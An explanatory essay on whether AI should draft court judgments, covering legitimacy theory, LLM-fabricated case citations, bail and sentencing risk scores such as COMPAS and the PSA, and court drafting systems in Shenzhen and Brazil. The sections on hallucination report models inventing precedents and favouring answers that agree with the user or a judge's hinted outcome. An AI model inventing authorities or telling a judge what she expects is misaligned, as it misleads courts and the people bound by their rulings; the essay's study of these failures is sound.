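# Should AI Draft Judicial Decisions, and How Could Their Legitimacy Be Preserved?

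## What a court decision must do, and where AI can take part

In AI-assisted drafting of judicial decisions, a large language model (LLM) writes some or all of a court's decision, and a human judge then reviews and signs it. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to written requests. In an automated decision, by contrast, a system determines the outcome and no human judge decides the case. A written decision, which lawyers call a judgment or an opinion, can be enforced, unlike most documents. Once a judge has signed an order to pay, for example, officials can collect the money. Courts began to try LLMs after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) report that the technology has reached judicial work in China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Colombia and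 India.

### One debt claim, from filing to judgment

A small dispute shows where software can take part in a court decision. Maria lends Tom €4,000 under a written agreement. The repayment date passes and she sues for the full sum. Tom says he gave her €1,500 in cash one evening in March, which Maria denies. He has no receipt, only a text message he sent her the next morning: "Glad that's partly sorted."

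Law students learn to break the judge's job into issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use this scheme to describe where AI has difficulty. They note that it has no separate step for the facts, which are nearly all that is in dispute in Maria's case.

The claim first has to reach the right court. Software can check the form and the fee and sort the case by type and value. Sorting can involve some law, though of a kind that a person can check quickly. For example, if Tom lives in another EU country, Maria may be able to choose between an ordinary national action and the European Small Claims Procedure, and national law determines which court hears the latter (in Finland, only the Helsinki District Court).

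Next, a model can summarise the case file, including the claim, the defence, the bank statements and the messages, in a page or two. The main danger is omission. If the summary leaves out Tom's text message, a busy judge may never look for it. Tom's own wording can also mislead the model. Suppose he has no lawyer and writes that he and Maria "settled" in March, meaning that he paid part of the debt. To a lawyer, a settlement is an agreement that ends the dispute. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without lawyers, identifies accepting a user's mistaken legal premise and building an answer on it as the most worrying failure, and probably the most common.

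Then someone must find the rules on loans, interest and time limits, in the version that applied at the relevant date. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that about half cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a dead woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model using the current text awarded the sister the money. Averaged over 13 models, using the current text of amended law lowered scores by only 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, but in the sister's case it would have reversed the result.

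Software can also predict outcomes. A program trained on past judgments might estimate that debtors who claim an undocumented cash payment lose eight times out of ten. But that estimate is about other debtors, and the judge has to find out whether this one paid. As Linna and Linna point out, more legal training data does not help a model establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. A judge who is still unsure after considering the evidence must rule anyway. Courts handle this through the burden of proof, which determines which party loses the point when a fact remains unproven. Usually each party must prove what it asserts, so if Tom cannot show that he paid, he owes the full €4,000. There are exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers.

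A model can go further and propose that the court find payment unproven and allow the claim in full, with interest from the due date. It can also write the reasons. In principle, a court could let the system decide. Linna and Linna do not rule this out for repetitive small claims that run on digital forms, where the parties themselves confirm that they have had enough opportunity to put their case. They regard an appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

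Lawyers become less favorable to AI along roughly this path. In surveys that Zhang and Xu collected, 79% of lawyers used LLM tools, while 83% of respondents thought it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice and 96% thought that an AI representing clients in court would go too far. The questions and respondents differed between surveys, so the size of the drop is not very informative.

### Drafting and deciding

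A judge decides Maria's case by settling whether Tom paid and what follows from that. The decision must also be drafted, that is, put into words. These two tasks are clearly separate if the judge hears the parties, concludes that the message is too vague to prove a payment, and instructs a model to write that up. Judges have long worked in a similar way with law clerks, the junior lawyers who assist them.

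The line is harder to draw when the judge opens the file and finds a finished draft in which Tom loses. She has the same formal powers as before and can reject the draft, but she is now likely to ask whether anything is wrong with the text instead of whether Tom paid. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of a first figure, outcome or draft on a later judgment. A judge who sees only one draft also has part of the weighing done for her, because its reasons are selective. A competent draft against Tom will mention the text message in half a sentence, as too vague to count, whereas a competent draft in his favour would quote it and dwell on the timing.

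Judges working without AI do not always decide first and write afterwards. Posner (2023), a former US appeals judge, holds that how judges make up their minds is bound to influence how they write opinions. He complains that they are rarely candid about this and like to present themselves as technicians who merely apply the law. Even without AI, then, it is unclear how judges reach their decisions. A judge who changes her mind while writing is still making the decision herself, but it is much less clear whether she is doing so when she reads a proposed outcome, finds it acceptable and signs.

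### What a judgment contains, and for whom

A judgment states the facts the court found, the law it applied, its reasons and its order. In Maria's case, the judgment might take two pages to describe the loan and the disputed evening in March, state the rule that a debtor must prove payment, explain why a vague message was not enough proof, and order Tom to pay €4,000 with interest.

Tom, the reader with the most at stake, wants to know whether the court considered his message and why it was not enough. If he appeals, the higher court needs to see which findings and which rule produced the result, since otherwise it has nothing to review. Later litigants need the part of the reasoning on which the result depends (lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*), as opposed to remarks made in passing. Courts do not label which is which, and Linna and Linna count telling the two apart among the hardest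 tasks for AI, because the *ratio* is an abstraction that the reader has to construct from the text. The public has an interest in seeing that courts treat people like Tom according to rules, even if hardly anyone will read this judgment.

Writing for an audience can conflict with reporting how one actually decided. *"Sociological Legitimacy" in Supreme Court Opinions*, an article on the US Supreme Court, rejects the usual premise that an opinion openly shows the court's thinking. It argues that in controversial cases the justices care at least as much about winning their readers' allegiance as about showing how they reasoned. LLMs are very good at writing acceptable prose, so the case for machine drafting would be easy to make if a judgment only had to be accepted.

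### Three kinds of legitimacy

Why should Tom pay if he knows that he handed over the cash and the court got it wrong? The usual answer is that the judgment is legitimate. Fallon distinguished legal, sociological and moral senses of legitimacy in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005) and restated them in *Author's Response* (2020). A judgment is legally legitimate if the body that the law requires made it by the procedure that the law requires. It is sociologically legitimate if people in fact accept the court's authority, including when they lose. It is morally legitimate if, because of who made it and how, it deserves respect, and normally obedience, even from those who think it mistaken.

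One kind of legitimacy can exist without the others. Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which may have been widely accepted in Germany in the 1930s but had no moral legitimacy. *The Supreme Court's Legitimacy Dilemma* (Grove, 2019) describes a conflict between legal and sociological legitimacy: in politically charged times, justices may feel pressure to depart from their own view of the law to protect the court's public standing. A decision could also keep its legal form but lack moral legitimacy, for example if a properly appointed judge signed a machine's draft of Maria's judgment without reading it. The right court would have ruled, the signature would be genuine, and Tom, unaware of what had happened, might well accept the result, but no judge would have weighed his evidence. Conversely, a judge could use AI carefully and lawfully, and the public could still reject the result because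 a machine was involved.

Fallon also argues that a decision can be legitimate without being correct. No court gets everything right, and the concept of legitimacy is meant to explain why people should respect rulings they disagree with. A mistake in an AI-assisted judgment therefore does not by itself make the judgment illegitimate, just as a human judge's mistake would not. Accuracy is not enough to make a judgment legitimate either, because Fallon traces moral legitimacy to democratic accountability, just results and fair procedure, and a better model contributes mainly to the results.

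### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a case

Developers first train an LLM on a large collection of documents until it predicts well what text comes next. They then train it further to give the kinds of answers users want. When asked to draft a judgment, the LLM writes one small piece at a time, choosing each from the pieces likely to follow the text so far. This procedure does not by itself involve looking anything up.

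A legal citation has a rigid form, with party names, a volume number, an abbreviated law report title, a page and a year. A model that has processed many citations can produce another as easily as it produces a grammatical sentence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the fabricated example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A case, quotation or fact that a model invents and presents as real is often called a hallucination. The best-known early instance is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases and a 5,000-dollar fine there.

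Why does this happen to systems that get so much else right? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing with an easier job, that of looking at a statement and answering yes or no to whether it is valid. Any model can do this job if one counts as valid whatever it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that, roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the yes/no job,

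less some correction terms that are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, both rates can be close to zero. A birthday follows from nothing else one knows, and neither does the volume and page of a court decision. For arbitrary facts of this sort, the theory puts the rate of falsehoods after initial training at no less than the share of the facts that occur exactly once in the training text. A landmark precedent occurs thousands of times. An ordinary ruling on a cash repayment may occur once. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) fits this picture: an annotator marked 66.9% of the models' references to precedents as false, against 14.8% of their references to statutes.

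Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. They propose marking tests differently. A test could, for instance, instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deduct nine points for each error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), citing earlier work, reports another problem: human raters, whose preferences guide later training, favour answers that agree with them. A judge who hints at the outcome she expects may therefore get support for it even if the law provides none.

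False citations have not declined steadily in newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with GPT-3.5, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024 and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. They would not have counted a wrong page, an altered quotation or a real case cited for something it does not support.

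Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this problem by first fetching relevant documents, such as statutes and earlier judgments, from which the model then writes its answer. According to Linna and Linna, this significantly reduces fabrications but does not eliminate them. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a tool for searching Thai statutes, 27 scored higher on legal questions than they had without it, and six scored lower. Statutes are easier to search than precedents, however, because they are a closed and well-indexed set. For precedents, the most common retrieval methods look for similar wording, which Linna and Linna observe is not the same as legal similarity. A search for precedents for Maria's case could return twenty judgments about cash and miss the one about vague messages.

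There may also be no suitable precedent. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models recognise this, using 5,314 passages from US opinions, each with a list of possible statements of what an earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so that the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly low-cost models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the strongest systems may do better. In a pilot, Demir also asked one of them, GPT-6 Luna, to rate its confidence, and the ratings averaged 91% for its wrong choices. This problem matters as much for Tom's missing receipt as for citations, because applying the burden of proof requires recognising when the evidence is insufficient.

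Courts now regularly encounter content invented by AI. Bloomberg Government (2025), in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported 712 decisions worldwide that dealt with such content, citing Charlotin's database. Demir reports that by October 2026 the database listed 2,203 court matters, some of them involving judges' own orders. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that one can detect only by reading the case.

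### Where the two sides start

Supporters of AI drafting point first to delay and cost. If Maria waits three years for a hearing and pays a lawyer more than Tom owes her, her right to the money is worth very little. Long waits are common in countries with heavy backlogs, such as Pakistan. A judge who receives a usable draft could hear more cases or spend longer on the hard ones. Linna and Linna accept that AI could save courts time, but caution that checking and correcting its work may cancel the saving, and they recommend starting with simple cases. Opponents argue that because the law will force Tom to pay, the decision belongs to a person who has considered his evidence, can explain the result and answers for it if it is wrong. To reduce delay, they would appoint more judges or simplify procedure before handing over any part of the judging. Supporters reply that the judge still reads and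 signs the decision, but the strength of that reply depends on what she does with the draft before signing it.

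## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges used advice from algorithms long before ChatGPT, and they too could ignore it. The advice came from risk assessment instruments, which turn facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), probation and parole departments used these tools first, to plan supervision and treatment, and sentencing courts adopted them later. Judges already have to predict how a defendant will behave when they set bail or pass sentence, and supporters hope that statistics will improve those predictions. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes a benefit for defendants too, since courts could shorten or waive prison sentences for people who are very unlikely to offend again.

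### From nine facts to a recommendation

Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest, when they set the conditions for a defendant's release before trial. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers used court records from about 300 US jurisdictions to find the nine factors that best predict trouble before trial. These are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier jail or prison sentence. Race and gender are not among them.

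Each answer earns a whole number of points. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's synthesis of research on these tools, explains that the weights seem to come from logistic regression, with the results rounded to make scoring easy. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome.

Suppose police arrest Daniel, who is 21, for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains the tool's public point tables. For the risk of a new arrest, Daniel gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. His total of seven out of 13 converts to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The pending charge adds more points to this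 score than any other answer could, although no court has found him guilty of it. If he were 23, the score would be 4. For the risk of missing court, he gets four points out of seven, which also converts to a 4. He gets two points on a separate count for violence, where the tool raises a "violence flag" only at four.

To turn the scores into advice, each jurisdiction must write a table that matches them to release conditions before it uses the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as resources and tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit. Two counties could therefore give Daniel the same scores but opposite recommendations, though the judge could depart from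 either.

Daniel's lawyer can check every step. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show all nine answers and the three scores separately on each report. COMPAS, the other well-known American tool, uses the criminal file and an interview to score the risks of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten, but its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret. A defendant can therefore correct a wrong answer on the form, but cannot find out how much the correction should change the score.

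COMPAS is hard to inspect mainly because its owner keeps its workings secret. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it concluded that it resembles a simple sum of weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk tools in use rely on old-fashioned statistics of this kind, and they found one real application of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### How well the scores predict

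The usual measure of a risk score is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used at sentencing, found values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. When it included smaller studies, the values ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82.

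At an AUC of 0.7, then, a tool puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That is useful information, but the judge at Daniel's bail hearing needs to know how often people with his score are arrested again, which the AUC does not measure. For that, she needs to know whether the tool is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% are arrested again. Very few validation studies report calibration.

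Even a well-calibrated risk score describes a group and leaves open what any one member will do, just as an estimate that debtors like Tom usually lose leaves open whether Tom paid. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high on COMPAS's violence scale even if they have never committed a violent offense. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

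The tools may also not predict reoffending itself. Most studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but the police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police are looking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because courts can record those directly.

### The ProPublica dispute and the arithmetic behind it

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people low risk about half as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate.

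Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed data on 6,150 of these defendants and confirmed the patterns both sides had reported. She also proved that when the two groups reoffend at different rates, any score with the pattern Northpointe defended must have some imbalance in its errors.

The proof only requires counting. Suppose a tool labels each member of a group high or low risk. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.

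Out of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong high-risk labels, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both.

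| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A high-risk label is correct 60% of the time in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one if they belong to the group with the higher reoffending rate. The tool's designers could lower that group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its high-risk labels correct, but the tool would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. This conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or every high-risk label is correct.

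In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which raised the ratio further.

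A judge who reads "high risk" needs the label to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favors equal precision. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, and so to want equal false positive rates. Chouldechova treats the choice between these kinds of equality as a social and ethical one that statistics cannot settle, and points out that the effects of unequal errors depend on how the label is used. Unequal false positives do harm if high-risk people get longer sentences, but the label may benefit them if it leads to extra help.

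The base rates are disputable because they count only recorded reoffending. If the police watch one group more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. But removing the software would not remove the trade-off, because the formula holds for any method of sorting people into two classes, including a judge's instinct. A judge's error rates are also much harder to measure when nobody has written down her predictions.

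### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to COMPAS. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing listed high COMPAS scores on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them, as did the judge, who ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

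Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, on three grounds. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not test a secret formula. He also has a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares him with a group. The tool also took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see the weights, but he had the same report as the judge and could have disputed any of its 21 questions and answers about his record. The court said group data would be a problem if it determined the sentence, but here it was one factor among several. The court also held that considering gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

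The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score has to carry five warnings:

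- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores pick out high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- The comparison sample is national, nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
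- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge later said that it would have been the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that he had given the scores "little or no weight". I doubt the court should have relied on his statement, because a judge has no way to observe the sentence he would have passed without the score.

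He also said that the scores had reinforced his assessment. Such support can make a judge more confident in a conclusion, and low scores might have led him to reconsider.

The justices were also uneasy about COMPAS. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider the tool but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand it. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

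A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the warnings will change little. The warnings mention criticisms without indicating how serious they are, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Most judges could not work that out themselves, particularly when the formula is secret. Judges are also under pressure to use the tools, both from institutions that endorse them and from anchoring. The comment favors excluding secret tools, or restricting their use until more studies exist. Its argument about the warnings is plausible, but it does not test whether judges who read them sentence differently.

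### What judges did with the scores

A tool can predict well without improving decisions, because the judge may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better with it.

The best-known evidence in favor of algorithms compares them with judges. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, trained a machine learning model on bail cases. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they used the fact that the court assigned cases at random to lenient and strict judges. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%,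 but these figures come from simulations in which the model decides alone.

The strongest evidence on judges who receive a score and then decide for themselves comes from Dane County. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial there as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Researchers gave the judge the PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, so the judge still departed from it in about a quarter of the cases where it was available.

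The extra agreement brought no measurable benefit. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, and the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, often for people who would have caused no trouble. An LLM in the judge's place also did worse, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

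Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A 2019 version of the paper reported that sentences had become longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

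Some of the Virginia judges' departures from the recommendations look like disagreement about the purpose of a sentence. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges see it as a reason for leniency. In simulations, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that full compliance with the recommendations would mainly have raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants. Other departures are harder to defend, such as giving Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. However, the simulations suggest that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities overall.

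Whether judges are right to overrule a risk score seems to depend on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 bail judges, a minority of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. An average effect near zero, as in Dane County, could therefore be the result of good and bad overrides cancelling out.

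A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies looks more favorable to the tools. It found lower incarceration where courts had adopted them, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of all defendants had gone to jail before, about 39% would afterward. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts often adopt a tool together with other reforms, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the randomized trial and conclude that the effects on bail and sentencing have been at most modest. They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores.

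### From a score to a draft

Judges may not treat AI drafts with the same independence as risk scores. A score is one number about one question, and a judge can set it aside in a sentence and carry on with her own reasoning. If she rejects a draft, she has to write the judgment herself and loses the time she hoped to save. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could therefore be much stronger with drafts than with scores.

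The safeguard in *Loomis* is also much weaker when an LLM drafts the decision. Wisconsin judges must give reasons for a sentence that are independent of the COMPAS score. Unlike COMPAS, an LLM can write those reasons, so a judge who signs its draft may give several sound reasons that came from the same source as the result they support.

The field studies are more useful as examples of how to test AI drafting. The PSA predicted moderately well but did not improve decisions in Dane County, so an AI model's score on a legal exam will not show whether judges rule better with its help. A court could give drafts to judges in a random half of suitable cases and compare the outcomes. The results would be harder to judge than in bail studies, where researchers can see whether a defendant came back to court. No later event shows whether a court was right to find Tom's payment unproven. Dyevre and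 Shahvaroughi chose to study risk scores partly because the correctness of a legal opinion is difficult to measure.

Researchers could count how often judges departed from the PSA because they had both the recommendation and the decision. With AI-assisted drafting, the public file normally contains only the signed judgment, so nobody can later tell what the judge changed unless the court also keeps the draft.

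## How courts and judges produce AI drafts today

Courts that draft with AI differ most in whether the judge decides before or after the model writes. Most public descriptions of these systems come from the courts that run them, so the figures they report warrant some caution.

### Shenzhen, from filing to judgment

The most fully described system belongs to the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China. They launched it for civil and commercial cases on June 28, 2024, and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. According to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a newspaper report on the courts' own white paper, the developers split the handling of a case into five stages and 85 procedures, then looked in each for checking and paperwork that AI could take over.

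第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar John Zhuang Liu, reports that the court and a Chinese AI company further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to questions from court staff. Eleven judges worked on the project full time, in a role Liu compares to that of product managers. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) states instead that the first version ran on the Supreme People's Court's own model. This is hard to reconcile with Sprick's *AI for China’s Courts* (2026), which says that model was introduced in November 2024, five months after the Shenzhen launch.

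If Maria sued Tom in Shenzhen, software would first help a judge check whether her claim met the conditions for registration. A second module would extract the parties, dates, amounts and evidence from the electronic file and build an index for the judge to correct. According to the white paper, this can sometimes cut a day of reading to less than an hour. Before the hearing, the system would list the points in dispute and suggest questions, such as where Tom got €1,500 in cash that evening.

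During the hearing, it also records what both sides say and flags what remains unclear. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* describes a case in which the system detected inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. The judge, Fu Luqi, asked the parties about them and credited the system with helping her finish a long dispute in a single hearing.

Judges and the model work in a fixed order, according to Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025). The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. In Maria's case, the judge would enter that Tom had not proved the payment and owed €4,000. The model would then explain why "Glad that's partly sorted" is too vague, and the judge would correct the text and sign it. Liu visited about twenty judges and developers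 between July and November 2024, the system's first months. The 2026 white paper describes the same order and adds that the system is not allowed to offer a conclusion at one click.

Even a judge who keeps to this order decides the case with help from AI. By the time she enters her decision, the model has selected the facts in her index, framed the dispute and suggested what to ask. If the index leaves out Tom's message, a model that writes reasons for her conclusion is unlikely to restore it. Deciding what a dispute is about is part of judging it, even if the judge can correct the list, though Liu maintains that the AI makes no substantive judgments.

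Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding the outcome before AI drafts the reasons, however good the models become, because judges will remain accountable for the result. That seems too confident, since an accountable judge could instead check a draft that already contains an outcome. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes a judge named Zhao who generated over 70% of a draft judgment with one click after a hearing. Zhao found the "reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory, which suggests that the AI may have supplied the outcome too. Liu and Li worry instead that, in their three-step process, having AI write reasons for a judge's first view may harden that view, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

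立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for Hong Kong's legislature, reports that the Shenzhen courts had produced 160,000 AI-assisted documents by March 2025. The courts' own count had reached 678,000 by the end of August 2026. Newsgd reports that preparing a document once took an hour and now takes less than five minutes. These figures don't measure how much of the text judges rewrite or how long they spend checking it.

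Not all judges in Shenzhen find the system useful. According to Liu, many resisted it at first, but most changed their minds after trying it. A senior judge in company cases valued its memory because he could overlook a detail in a complicated file even after writing everything down. Judges who handle small loans remained uninterested because their cases rarely need complex reasoning. Their lack of interest complicates the common advice to begin AI drafting with simple cases, even though those are the safest place to try it.

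To limit fabricated citations, the system retrieves material from an official legal database and links each passage to its source. Liu reports that judges see almost no invented statutes. He also points out that Chinese judges cannot base their reasons on earlier cases, which makes retrieval easier. A low error rate in Shenzhen would therefore be weak evidence of how accurate such a system would be for a court in New York, where the judge needs precedents.

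Shenzhen's AI-assisted trial system is spreading. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that 23 local courts in 11 provinces are trying its functions through the Supreme People's Court's national platform. Zheng writes in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that courts in dozens more cities will follow. Liu expects this expansion to be expensive. Some courts in central and western China may not need the system because they have lighter caseloads and fewer digital files.

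Shenzhen has moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. One type extracts facts and does legal calculations for a particular kind of dispute. Another tracks deadlines, prepares procedural documents once a judge has confirmed them, and archives closed cases. Guidelines that the Shenzhen court issued with two research institutes forbid giving an agent the power to decide, according to SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*.

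Other Chinese systems reportedly give the judge a recommendation first. *JUDGEGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Xiao Zhi, which Hangzhou courts have used since 2019 to summarize disputes, evaluate evidence and draft documents. In some settings, judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. The paper also reports that the Supreme People's Court's model alerts a supervisor when a judge departs from its recommendation. Its account of China relies on public documents and other scholars' work, and it describes the overall extent of AI assistance in judicial decisions as unclear. If this description is right, though, agreeing with the system is much less trouble for these judges, even though they keep the formal power to disagree.

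### Brazil's court-built tools

Each Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Ferrari and colleagues, including a federal judge who helped write Brazil's rules on judicial AI, describe two ways generative models entered the courts. Judges began using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own, often through personal subscriptions, to summarize files, compare witness statements and draft questions for witnesses. Meanwhile, courts built their own tools.

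Brazil's Supreme Court launched MARIA in December 2024. It drafts summaries of opinions and the headnotes above them, and the justices edit and approve the text. This is a modest use, because the decision already exists and anyone can compare the headnote with it. A badly written headnote could still do harm, because a busy lawyer may read nothing else.

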